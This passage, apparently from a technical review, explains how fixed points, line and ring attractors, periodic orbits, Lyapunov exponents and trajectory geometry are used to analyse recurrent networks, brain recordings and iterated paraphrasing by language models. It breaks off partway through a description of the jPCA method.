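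The activity of individual units in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews looked too complicated to interpret, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. Over 1,000 test reviews, the first two or three components accounted for about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM reading the same reviews were spread over many more dimensions, so the low dimensionality came from training and not from the reviews alone. Within the space of these few components, the trained network's state started near the centre and moved towards one end for favourable reviews and the other end for unfavourable ones.

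With the input set to zero, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network. They lay close to a one-dimensional curve aligned with the readout weights, which convert the final state into a prediction. The slowest mode lasted about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so a word at the beginning can still influence the prediction at the end, but only through these few modes.

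The linear equations can be used to trace the effect of a single word. Suppose that "amazing" occurs 100 words before the end of a review. Its word vector x changes the state by Bx, and the input projection ℓ · Bx, where ℓ is the left eigenvector, is the part of this change that enters the slowest mode. If the projection is 0.05 (an invented number) and the eigenvalue is 0.999, then 0.05 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.045 remains after 100 words. This remainder lies along the right eigenvector, which points along the curve of fixed points, so it raises the review's final score.

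A neutral word such as "table" also changes the state, but its input projection is close to zero. If the projection is 0.001, only 0.0009 remains after 100 words. The rest of the change is in faster modes, and a mode with a time constant of five words shrinks by a factor of almost half a billion in that time. Contributions from different words add up, so the network approximately counts the good words and subtracts the bad ones.

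Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked this account with 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. Across the fixed points, the average input projection was near zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones. The right eigenvector also matched the direction of the curve much better than random directions did. The linear approximation has an error of about 10% per step, and these errors accumulate, so the equations can explain the effect of a word but cannot replace the network.

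Comparing the networks with a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, indicates how much of their accuracy a counting mechanism leaves unexplained. On IMDB the classifier scored 88.5%, and none of the four recurrent networks beat it. On Yelp it scored 93.4%, while the gated networks scored between 95.1% and 95.8%, so these networks probably used something besides word counts. They may have learned to handle phrases such as "not bad". In later work, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that a modifier such as "not" moves the network's state off the line into additional dimensions.

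The line attractor appeared in nearly every combination of network and dataset, although the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. The study's main weakness is that it did not test whether damaging or shifting the line would change the networks' classifications. Several measurements agree, but that is weaker evidence than a successful intervention.

### More classes

Classifying text into two classes requires one running total. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to more classes in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*. With three classes, the network's states filled a flat, two-dimensional triangle, although the researchers had expected the network to keep three totals.

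This is because the output stage converts the class scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score. The scores (5, 3, 1) and (15, 13, 11), for example, give identical probabilities. Only the differences between scores affect the result, and three scores have two independent differences. A network with N exclusive classes therefore needs to keep N − 1 numbers, and its states fill a shape called a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

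Aitken and colleagues first tested this in an artificial language with one "evidence" word for each class and one neutral word. The correct class was the one whose word occurred most often. Each evidence word pushed the state towards its class's corner of the triangle, by about the same amount wherever the state was. The neutral word hardly moved it. With N classes, for N up to ten, N − 1 dimensions held more than 95% of the variance. Networks trained on news articles and encyclopedia entries had less regular versions of the same shapes. In the news network, "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner.

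The slow modes matched this geometry. Networks with three classes had only two modes that lasted about as long as a document, and both lay in the plane of the triangle. Most other disturbances decayed within a few tokens. Networks with four classes had three long-lasting modes.

For star ratings, the states filled a plane rather than a single line from bad to good, even though one to five stars form an ordered scale. One direction roughly corresponded to how favourable a word was and the other to how strong it was. Several uses of "poor" therefore did not have the same effect as one "horrible", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars instead of being ignored. Networks trained on an artificial dataset with both properties behaved the same way, but those trained on a dataset with favourability alone did not.

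When several labels can apply at once, the total amount of evidence matters as well as the differences between labels. Aitken and colleagues trained networks to tag comments with "admiration", "approval", both or neither. The networks needed two independent totals instead of one, and their states spread over a plane. In the artificial version of the task, the states filled a square. With N such labels, they are expected to fill an N-dimensional cube.

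The dimension can also be predicted from the data, without looking at a network. Aitken and colleagues counted how often each word occurred in each class and calculated how many independent patterns were needed to describe the resulting table. Both the three-class news data and the star ratings needed two, the same as in the networks. Predicting the dimension is a stronger test than describing a shape after the fact. However, the dimension also depends on training. A strong penalty on large weights lowered it, and a weak penalty could raise it. For the emotion labels, the match depended on making the label combinations equally common.

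### Fifteen tasks in one network

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks to each perform 15 tasks of the kind used with monkeys. In a task called MemoryPro, the network receives a direction on a circle, remembers it during a delay and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. Fifteen of the network's inputs tell it which task to do. Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each phase of a task, so the researchers could look for fixed points in each phase separately. Partly for this reason, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated test cases, has since adopted the tasks.

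A network trained only on MemoryPro stored the direction as a position on an approximate ring attractor. During the delay, the ring lay in state-space directions that did not affect the network's output, which kept the network from responding too early. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated into directions that did affect the output. To check that this was one ring and not two, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from its delay value to its response value in steps of 5%, searched for fixed points at every step, and found the ring each time.

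Such reusable structures are called dynamical motifs. In the 15-task networks, tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring attractor. Two tasks that required only the category of a stimulus shared a pair of point attractors. Networks that were nearly ten times as large and had no noise, trained on two tasks, also shared motifs, which suggests that a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

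The researchers tested whether task performance depends on the motifs by grouping units according to the phases in which their activity varied most with the stimulus, then silencing one group at a time. Silencing the group associated with delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the fixed point for the stimulus stayed in about the same place, but the ring no longer rotated properly into the output directions. Silencing the group associated with opposite responses disrupted MemoryAnti and left the fixed points and trajectories of MemoryPro almost unchanged.

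These lesions provide evidence that the sentiment study lacks, because damaging a particular structure impaired behaviour in a matching way. They were somewhat imprecise, since the boundaries between groups depended on an arbitrary cut-off and the researchers sometimes silenced two neighbouring groups together. The method also works best when units cannot have negative activations. In networks with tanh units, similar motifs existed but were spread across the units, so silencing a few units would not isolate a motif.

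Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether a network could reuse its motifs. They froze a trained network and taught it a new task, MemoryAnti, by adjusting only that task's input weights. A network previously trained on two tasks that together contained the opposite response and the memory ring learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as one trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned an opposite response learned slowly or failed. The approach worked less well for two stimulus-matching tasks, each of which had a phase unlike anything in the other tasks.

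### The fine-tuning objection

Stable fixed points survive small changes to a network. If the slope at a fixed point is 0.17, a slightly different connection strength will still leave the slope well below 1. But almost any change in the weights, however small, destroys a line or ring attractor, as the change from 0.5 to 0.49 did in the pair of averaging units. Synapses in the brain fluctuate constantly, and noisy training will not tune an artificial network's weights perfectly. One objection is therefore that neither the brain nor a trained network can contain a true line attractor, so a line attractor cannot explain how either remembers a graded value.

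*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) starts with two units that inhibit each other: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂) and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁). Every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 where neither value is negative is a fixed point. The eigenvalue is 0 along the line and −2 across it.

Reducing the inhibition slightly, so that each unit receives 0.98 times the other's activity, removes the line of fixed points and leaves a single stable point where both units are at about 0.505. Increasing the factor to 1.02 instead produces two stable points at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a saddle between them. In the long run, both networks have completely different memories from the original. In the short run, though, a state in either network still reaches the neighbourhood of the old line with a time constant of about 0.5 time units, then moves along it with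 a time constant of about 50.

The path along which the state drifts is called a slow manifold. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Fenichel to show that such a path persists after any sufficiently small change to the rule if the attractor is bounded, the rule is smooth enough, and states approach the attractor much faster than they move along it. Continuous systems with kinks, such as this example, need extra conditions. The slow manifold has the same overall shape as the original attractor, lies close to it and still attracts nearby states. A ring, for instance, becomes either a limit cycle or a loop of alternating stable points and saddles.

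How long the memory remains useful depends on the drift. The average error over the manifold after time t is at most t times the highest speed on the manifold. With the inhibition at 0.98, the highest speed is about 0.014, so the average error after 10 units of time cannot exceed 0.14. The actual average is about 0.065. After 100 units the bound is uninformative, because it is about 1.43, the full length of the line, and no error can be larger than that.

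Ságodi and colleagues then trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs of 64 to 256 units on two tasks that required remembering an angle. All the solutions had a ring-shaped slow manifold. Most had separate stable points on the ring, and a few had limit cycles. After 256 steps, the length of the training trials, the errors were within the predicted limit. Some networks that did equally well over 256 steps did very differently over longer periods, because the angle eventually drifted to the nearest stable point and the networks had different numbers of these points.

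The experimental design makes this outcome somewhat more likely. Training added noise to the networks' states, which encourages strong attraction to the ring, and the analysis included only networks that performed well. The theory guarantees that a network with a slow manifold has dynamics close to some rule with a perfect continuous attractor, but that rule may not correspond to any setting of the network's weights, because the theory considers all possible rules.

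Even so, the reply is convincing for tasks of limited length. It also means that anyone who claims to have found a line attractor should say how long the memory lasts. With a time constant of 1,000 tokens, the first word of a 175-word review keeps about 84% of its influence until the end, but after 5,000 words it would keep less than 1%. Fast and slow modes are also less clearly separated in the sentiment network than in the two-unit example. The sentiment network's next two modes last about 100 tokens, long enough to carry information over half a review, so a single line only approximates its memory.

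### From these networks to current language models

All these networks are smaller and older than current language models. The three-bit network had 1,000 units, and the 15-task network used for the lesions had 128. The text networks date from 2019 and 2020 and sort documents into a few classes, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every position. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that adding up evidence cannot solve language modelling by itself, but they think it may be part of the solution.

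Al Mubasher and Awad discuss the LSTM and GRU alongside newer recurrent designs such as S4 and Mamba, which are state-space models. A layer in S4 or Mamba updates its state h as h → Ah + Bx, where x is the input to the layer. In Mamba, A and B depend on x, but for any given input the update is still linear in h, and the eigenvalues of A are below 1 in magnitude.

This limits the attractors such a model can have. If the same token arrives repeatedly, the first layer settles into a single fixed point from any starting state. The second layer then receives a constant input and settles too, as does each later layer. Unless its output is fed back as input, the model cannot hold three bits in eight stable fixed points as Sussillo and Barak's network did. It can still keep a running total for a long time if the relevant eigenvalues stay close to 1 while it processes uninformative words. Time constants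 should therefore be more informative for these models than a count of fixed points. This conclusion follows from the update rule alone. Identifying the slow directions a trained state-space language model actually uses would require measurements like those in the sentiment study, which examined only the older designs.

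## Periodic orbits and chaos

A network can also compute without settling at a fixed point. Its state may cycle, as in the unit h → tanh(−2h), or evolve chaotically. Jacobians remain the main tool in both cases, but the analyst multiplies them along a trajectory instead of examining one at a single point.

### Multipliers

A period-k orbit is a set of k different states that the network visits in turn before it returns to the first. Each state is a fixed point of the update rule applied k times. The orbit's stability depends on the product of the update rule's Jacobians at the k states, multiplied in the order the network visits them. The eigenvalues of this product are the orbit's multipliers. As with a fixed point, the orbit is stable if all of them have magnitude below 1 and unstable if any has magnitude above 1.

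The map x → rx(1 − x) has slope r(1 − 2x). At r = 3.2, the state settles into alternating between 0.513 and 0.799, where the slopes are −0.083 and −1.917. Their product, the multiplier, is 0.16, so a small displacement shrinks to 16% of its size on each round of the cycle, although one of the two steps nearly doubles it. At r = 3.5, the 2-cycle lies at 0.429 and 0.857, where the slopes are 0.5 and −2.5. The multiplier is now −1.25, so a small displacement changes sign and grows by a quarter on each round. The 2-cycle still exists, but almost every trajectory converges to a stable cycle of period 4 instead.

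An unstable orbit is easy to mistake for a stable one in a short recording. At r = 3.5, a state that starts 0.001 away from the lower point is still within 0.01 of it 20 steps later, so it would appear to alternate steadily. A claim to have found an unstable periodic orbit therefore requires evidence that the whole state recurs under the same rule, with either the same input or an input that repeats in step with the orbit. It also requires a measured multiplier whose magnitude exceeds 1 by more than the measurement error.

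A loop in a plot of two principal components is not enough to show a periodic orbit, because the trajectory may not close in the dimensions the plot leaves out. Rotations of single units across the layers of the language model Llama have the same problem, and the update rule also changes at every layer. A model that repeats its layers could have a periodic orbit, because it applies the same rule on each pass and its full state could return to an earlier value.

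### The search for orbits in brain recordings

A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. At r = 3.9, where the logistic map is chaotic, its 2-cycle lies at 0.359 and 0.897 and has a multiplier of −3.41. A trajectory that comes within 0.001 of the lower point follows the cycle for about three rounds, after which it is 0.04 away. It then moves away until it comes close to another orbit. In *Applying Periodic Orbit Theory to Understand and Control Neuronal Networks*, Schiff calls the orbits a skeleton for the dynamics and points out that they also offer a means of control. Because the trajectory keeps passing near an orbit, a small push at the right moment can hold it there.

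Physiologists don't know the rule behind their recordings, so they have to estimate it locally. *Extracting unstable periodic orbits from chaotic time series data* describes a transformation that concentrates the data on the orbits. A one-variable version uses three successive values of the chaotic map, such as x₁ = 0.7400, x₂ = 0.7504 and x₃ = 0.7305. The second change is −1.91 times the first, so the estimated local slope s is −1.91. A straight line with that slope through (x₁, x₂) has its fixed point at (x₂ − s·x₁)/(1 − s), or 0.7436. The map's true fixed point is also at 0.7436, where its slope is −1.9. The same formula applied to 0.200, 0.624 and 0.915, which are far from the fixed point, gives 1.55, a value the map never takes.

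Over a long recording, estimates made near an orbit form a peak, while the others scatter. The software toolbox *NoLiTiA* (2021) repeats the transformation 100 times by default to sharpen the peaks.

Francis and colleagues (1998), in *Periodic orbits*, reported unstable orbits in data from three levels of organisation in the mammalian brain. Faure and Korn (1997), in *A nonrandom dynamic component in the synaptic noise of a central neuron*, recorded the background activity of Mauthner cells, which are large neurons in fish, and offered unstable orbits as evidence that the activity was partly chaotic.

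In *Differentiability Implies Continuity in Neuronal Dynamics*, Francis, So and colleagues searched windows of 128 interspike intervals for periodic orbits. They ran the transformation once with the estimated slopes and once with the slopes set to zero. With zero slopes, a peak shows only that certain intervals are common, so comparing the two runs indicates how much the local dynamics add. In one recording they marked two period-1 orbits, at intervals of about 960 and 985 milliseconds. However, such searches had found no orbits over long stretches, which they describe as troublesome.

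Random data produce peaks too, so these searches needed surrogate data, which are artificial series that share some properties of the recording but lack the structure being sought. A common method scrambles the timing of the recording's frequency components while preserving its distribution of values and its correlations over time. Researchers then search the surrogates in the same way as the recording. *Characteristic Spatial Scales in Earthquake Data* gives a score, K = (N − m)/σ, where N is the number of candidate orbits in the real data and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrogate counts. For example, if the real data contain 14 candidates and the surrogate counts have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, K is 3, which is the threshold used in the earthquake study.

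A high score excludes only the kind of noise from which the surrogates were built. An ordinary rhythm with some noise on top would also beat them without being chaotic. To exclude that explanation, one can use pseudo-periodic surrogates, for which *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) gives the recipe:

1. Reconstruct a state for each moment by grouping the value with several earlier ones.
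2. Start at a randomly chosen state.
3. Jump to a nearby state, chosen at random with closer ones more likely.
4. Move to the state that followed it in the recording, and repeat from step 3.

The surrogate follows the same broad loop as the recording, but the jumps destroy the fine detail. A parameter sets how far the jumps reach. If it is too small, the surrogate copies the recording, and if it is too large, the surrogate is a plain shuffle. Shuffling whole cycles of the recording is simpler, but *Surrogate Test to Distinguish between Chaotic and Pseudoperiodic Time Series* warns that correlations between neighbouring cycles can make the test result look far more significant than it is. *Estimating the distribution of dynamic invariants* adds that estimates of quantities such as an attractor's dimension can never provide conclusive evidence of chaos.

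### Exact cycles in piecewise-linear networks

In an artificial network the rule is known, so an orbit can be calculated instead of inferred. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, introduced an algorithm called SCYFI that does this for networks with the rule z → Az + W max(z, 0) + h, where A and W are matrices and h is a constant vector. Such a network is linear as long as no unit changes sign. The search goes as follows:

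1. Choose a cycle length k and guess at random, for each of the k states, which units are positive.
2. Solve the linear equations that these guesses imply, which gives k candidate states.
3. Check the signs of the candidates. If they match the guesses and the cycle is not a shorter one already found, it is a real orbit, and its multipliers follow from the matrices.
4. If they don't match, use the candidates' signs as the next guess and return to step 2. After a set number of failures, start again from a new random guess.

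A single unit might follow z → −2z + 0.9 when z is positive and z → 0.4z + 0.9 when z is negative. In a search for fixed points, guessing that z is negative gives z = 1.5, which is positive and so not a real solution. Switching the guess to positive gives z = 0.3, a real fixed point that is unstable because the slope there is −2. In a search for 2-cycles, guessing that one point is positive and the other negative gives 0.7 and −0.5, a stable orbit with a multiplier of −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. Guessing that both points are positive only finds the fixed point again, which is why the algorithm needs several random starts.

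Trying every combination of signs is infeasible for larger networks, because M units and a cycle of length k give about 2ᴹᵏ combinations, or roughly 10¹⁵ for ten units and a 5-cycle. In tests on two-unit networks, the number of combinations SCYFI had to try grew only in proportion to k. Eisenmann and colleagues' proof that the search is fast requires restrictions on the connection strengths. The orbits SCYFI finds are exact, but because it stops after a finite number of starts, it cannot rule out others.

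Another network, trained on the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron, had 6 state variables and 20 hidden units. The search found a stable 39-cycle in this network that corresponded to the neuron's spiking.

The algorithm can also be run at successive stages of training to look for bifurcations, which are changes in the number or stability of a network's fixed points and cycles. One kind, in which a stable fixed point or cycle goes to infinity, explains some sudden jumps in the training error. For example, the linear rule z → λz + 1 has its fixed point at 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9, 100 for λ = 0.99 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999. As λ approaches 1, the fixed point goes to infinity, and even tiny changes in λ move it a long way. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the gradient used for training becomes infinite when a stable fixed point or cycle disappears like this. Another kind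 of bifurcation, in which an orbit collides with a boundary between linear regions, makes the gradient vanish.

In the network trained on the neuron, one jump in the error coincided with a bifurcation of the first kind. The network had been producing realistic spikes, but then its state diverged to minus infinity. Mixing states inferred from the data into the network's own states during training provably prevents this if the proportion is right.

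### Storing a memory in the timing of a cycle

A limit cycle can hold information in its phase, the state's position along the cycle at a given moment. In *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles in a working memory task*, Pals, Macke and Barak (2024) gave recurrent networks a reference oscillation taken from recordings of a rat's hippocampus, and then one of two brief stimuli. The networks had to produce an oscillation in step with the reference after one stimulus and half a cycle out of step after the other.

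For the analysis, they replaced the reference with a sine wave. They had also restricted the connectivity to rank two, so two numbers described the network's own activity and a third gave the phase of the reference. An oscillating input changes the network's update rule over time, but the changes repeat every cycle, so the researchers recorded the two activity values once per reference cycle. The function that takes each pair of values to the next, called a Poincaré map, stays the same from cycle to cycle. A fixed point of the map corresponds to a limit cycle of the network, and the eigenvalues of the map's Jacobian at that point are the limit cycle's multipliers.

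Trajectories from many starting states converged to one of two fixed points of the map. Each had multipliers below 1 in magnitude, so the network had two stable limit cycles, one per memory. As the researchers gradually strengthened a stimulus, the wrong cycle eventually lost its stability, leaving only the correct one stable. Both cycles were stable again once the stimulus ended, but by then the network was already on the correct one.

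This meets the standard of evidence for stable orbits, since the analysis covers the complete state and includes the multipliers. It is less informative about why cycles appear, because the task required an oscillation. Some networks solved the task differently, distinguishing the stimuli by the units' average activity instead of their phase. The solution depended on the training setup and the initial weights.

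Trained networks can develop limit cycles even when the task has no periodic component. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports them in networks trained to respond after a delay. Whether training produced limit cycles or slow points depended on the task and the learning rate. In *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, networks trained to match patterns developed stable fixed points, limit cycles or a combination. It is therefore risky to infer from one trained network that a task requires a particular kind of attractor.

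In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), some networks used a cycle to calculate. Each integer shifted the phase by its own nearly constant amount, whatever the phase was when it arrived, and the shifts added up. This suits modular arithmetic because phases wrap around. If a 1 moved the state by a third of a cycle and a 2 by two thirds, a 1 followed by a 2 would bring it back to the start, just as 1 + 2 equals 0 modulo 3.

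A network can oscillate during a memory task without storing the memory in a limit cycle. The networks in *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) kept information about a stimulus while their state spiralled towards a limit cycle, and lost it once the state reached the cycle. As training made the networks more accurate, their state approached the cycle more slowly.

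### Computing Lyapunov exponents

A chaotic trajectory never returns, so it has no period over which to multiply Jacobians. Lyapunov exponents replace the product over one round with a long-run average. A network with N units has N exponents, which together make up its Lyapunov spectrum. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, compute them like this:

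1. Run the network until it has reached its attractor, and discard that stretch.
2. Attach to the current state a set of perpendicular arrows of length 1, one for each exponent. They stand for tiny displacements.
3. At each step, multiply every arrow by the Jacobian at the current state, and advance the state.
4. Every few steps, make the arrows perpendicular again and rescale them to length 1, noting how much each one had stretched or shrunk. A standard matrix operation, the QR decomposition, does all of this at once.
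5. For each arrow, add up the logarithms of these factors and divide by the time elapsed.

Without step 4, all the arrows would turn towards the direction of fastest growth, and the calculation would give only the largest exponent.

The calculation uses the actual sequence of Jacobians, so it also works when the rule changes between steps. The alternating rules (a, b) → (0, 2a) and (a, b) → (2b, 0) both have eigenvalues of 0, but an arrow starting at (1, 0) doubles in length at every step. The largest exponent is therefore ln 2, about 0.69, which correctly indicates growth.

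On a period-k orbit of a map with one variable, the Lyapunov exponent is ln|μ|/k, where μ is the orbit's multiplier. The exponent is −0.92 for the stable 2-cycle at r = 3.2 and +0.11 for the unstable 2-cycle at r = 3.5. The positive value does not indicate chaos, because the orbit repeats. The attractor at r = 3.5 is a 4-cycle, whose exponent is −0.87. Step 1 is meant to avoid mistaking an unstable cycle's positive exponent for a sign of chaos.

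*Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022) interprets the signs of Lyapunov exponents in the usual way. A positive exponent means chaos, a zero exponent means a limit cycle or a motion that almost repeats, and all negative exponents mean convergence to a fixed point. This is correct in continuous time, where a displacement along a limit cycle neither grows nor shrinks, but it can fail in discrete time. The logistic map's stable 2-cycle at r = 3.2 has a negative exponent, as a stable fixed point would, so the exponent alone cannot distinguish them.

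Engelken and colleagues studied random networks whose connection strengths have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of g/√N. In large networks, activity decays to zero if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1. Just above that threshold, the largest Lyapunov exponent is about (g − 1)²/2 per unit time constant. At g = 1.1, a small difference between two trajectories therefore takes about 200 time constants to grow by a factor of 2.7, so the chaos could easily go undetected in a short simulation.

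The spectrum also yields the dimension of the attractor. One adds the exponents from the largest down, stopping before the sum turns negative. The dimension is the number of exponents added, plus their sum divided by the absolute value of the next exponent. Exponents of 0.5, 0 and −1, for instance, give a dimension of 2 + 0.5/1 = 2.5. In the random networks with continuous-time dynamics, the dimension grew in proportion to the number of units but stayed below 10% of it. The activity of 1,000 units therefore occupied fewer than 100 dimensions, even though it looked completely disordered. Fluctuating input could reduce the dimension drastically, which matters for networks that receive a new input at every step.

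The results for trained networks are more modest. Engelken and colleagues found that the spectrum measures how errors spread and how stable a network becomes under different learning algorithms. Some features of the spectrum correlate with accuracy, but according to *Lyapunov-Guided Representation*, which features matter depends on the task and is hard to tell in advance. The exponents also give little information about what a network computes. For example, a network that stores three bits in eight stable fixed points has only negative exponents at rest, as does a network that loses all its information by settling to a single fixed point.

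### Language models that rewrite their own text

Researchers have also looked for cycles in generated text, treating each round of generation as a time step. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds, starting from 1,000 English sentences. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and open models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. Four models also paraphrased Chinese sentences. In each round, the model generated ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input.

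The researchers compared texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, scaled between 0 and 1. Their "2-periodicity degree" is 1 minus the average distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier. Among the models with reported scores, the degree for English ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

This score cannot establish a 2-cycle by itself, because a text that stopped changing would also score 1. A grid of distances between all pairs of rounds is better evidence. It looked like a chessboard because even-numbered paraphrases resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones, and the two groups differed. But most of these cycles were approximate. A score of 0.60 means that texts two rounds apart still differed by 40%.

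Wang and colleagues then tried to break the pattern, mostly with paragraphs:

- **Prompts:** choosing one of four prompts at random in each round left the chessboard in place. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Texts two rounds apart then differed by 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.
- **Models:** the pattern also survived alternation among four models.
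- **Sampling:** a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, increased the differences between rounds without removing the cycle. At still higher temperatures the output became nonsense.
- **Edits:** changing 5% of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 for synonyms, 0.66 for random insertions and deletions, and 0.62 for swapped words.

Their explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and since the model must not return B unchanged, something like A is a likely answer. One test supports this well. When the model also saw the previous version and had to differ from both, the texts repeated every three steps. Other tasks with similar scores provide weaker support. Translation back and forth scored 0.87, but its text alternates between two languages by design.

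Choosing the most probable candidate also made the process more repetitive than it would be in ordinary use. Picking a candidate at random made it less periodic.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, applied a stricter test, counting a repeat only when a sentence recurred character for character. They ran four models for 50 rounds on 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and news. When the models always took the most probable next token (greedy decoding), they usually reached a fixed text or a short cycle after a few rounds. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With sampling, the models produced many more distinct sentences. In a further test that used sampling on 450 paragraphs, GPT-4o-mini rarely repeated a whole paragraph within 50 rounds, though it often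 repeated individual sentences.

Under greedy decoding, a repeat is inevitable because a deterministic rule acting on a finite number of texts must eventually revisit one, but how early it happens needs explaining. In a simple null model, each text has a random successor from N possible paraphrases, and the first repeat comes after about 1.25√N rounds on average, or 40 rounds for 1,000 paraphrases. A repeat after five rounds would be typical only if N were about 16. The greedy models therefore used very few of the available paraphrases, or tended to return to the previous text, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

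A cycle in the text implies little about a model's internal states. Each round is a separate call, and only the text carries over. If exactly the same text and prompt return, the activations computed from them also return, apart from small numerical differences, but only because the model has received the same input twice. This does not show that the activations cycle while the model reads or writes a passage, or from layer to layer. An approximate cycle implies even less, since two similar texts can produce different activations. A text cycle also has no multiplier in the ordinary sense. The nearest substitute would be to edit the text once and measure how much of the change remains after each later round, but Wang and colleagues edited the text in every round.

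Other kinds of iterated rewriting converge without a cycle. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues passed texts along chains of language models, as in the game of telephone, and found that toxicity, positivity and difficulty moved towards equilibrium values. They estimated each equilibrium by regressing a text's final score on its initial one. If the final score were 0.3 plus 0.4 times the initial score, the equilibrium would be 0.5, and 40% of any initial difference from it would remain. Errors in measuring the initial scores also flatten the regression line, which can make the attraction look stronger than it is. *Mutation Without Variation* also describes a study in which models repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable. They restructured it heavily at first, and then successive versions became increasingly similar.

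The behavior of a recursive LLM loop also depends on the instruction it repeats. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) distinguishes loops that contract, oscillate or keep exploring, and notes that repeated paraphrasing may bring meanings closer together and repeated negation may push them apart.

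## Measuring the shape of trajectories

Calculating fixed points, multipliers and Lyapunov exponents requires a network's update rule. Measuring a trajectory's shape requires only recorded states, so researchers can do it for a brain, whose rule nobody knows, or for a language model, whose rule changes from layer to layer. But very different processes can produce the same shape, including processes with hardly any structure.

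### Speed, curvature and dimension

If h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the recorded states, the step from one to the next is v_t = h_(t+1) − h_t. The length of this step is the speed. Curvature is the angle between successive steps:

θ_t = arccos[ (v_t · v_(t+1)) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_(t+1)‖) ]

The path (0, 0) → (2, 0) → (3, 1) has steps (2, 0) and (1, 1), with speeds of 2 and 1.41. The dot product of the steps is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. Dividing it by 2 × 1.41 gives a cosine of 0.71, so the curvature is 45 degrees. Curvature is 0 degrees for a straight path and 180 degrees for a path that reverses direction.

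A path without any structure, in which every state is an independent random point, has a curvature of about 120 degrees. The middle of any three consecutive points is the end of one step and the start of the next, so the two steps tend to oppose each other, with a cosine of about −0.5. The curvature is about 90 degrees when the steps, rather than the states, are independent, as in a random walk.

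Many real sequences lie between these two cases. If the correlation between states is ρ at one step apart, ρ² at two steps, and so on, the cosine of the angle is about −(1 − ρ)/2. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the angle from 120 to about 110 degrees only because the states are more alike, since the path still has no tendency to continue in the same direction.

Principal component analysis starts from the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (h_t − h̄)(h_t − h̄)ᵀ, where h̄ is the mean of the n states. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. These variances give several measures of effective dimension. The simplest, d95, is the number of components needed to account for 95% of the variance. Another is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues. For variances of 90, 6, 2, 1 and 1, d95 is 2 and the participation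 ratio is 1.2. Both measures count linear directions, so they give 2 for a ring, although a single number specifies a position on it. Methods that use only each state's nearest neighbours would give about 1.

A low effective dimension does not necessarily indicate structure either. In a long random walk through a space of many thousands of dimensions, the k-th principal component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component explains 61%, the second explains 15%, and the first 12 together explain 95% (d95 = 12). The number of samples also limits the effective dimension, because n states span at most n − 1 dimensions.

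### Rotations in the motor cortex

The best-known dispute over such measures began when *Neural Population Dynamics During Reaching* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012) reported that activity in the motor cortex rotates when a monkey reaches for a target. The reaches were not rhythmic, yet the population state rotated in the same direction for different reaches, starting from a point that depended on the preparatory activity. The researchers took this as evidence for the dynamical view of the motor cortex.

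They found the rotations with a method called jPCA, which fits a system that can only rotate. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* describes a typical application, to 16 kinds of reach:

1. Average each neuron's activity over repetitions of the same reach, and smooth the result.
2. Keep the first six principal components, so that the state X is a list of six numbers.
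3. Fit the equation dX/dt = MX twice, once with any matrix M and once with M restricted to be skew-symmetric, meaning that M = −Mᵀ.
4. Use the eigenvectors of the skew-symmetric matrix to divide the six dimensions into three planes, each with its own speed of rotation.
5. Divide the R² of the restricted fit (the share of the variance it explains) by the R² of the unrestricted one.

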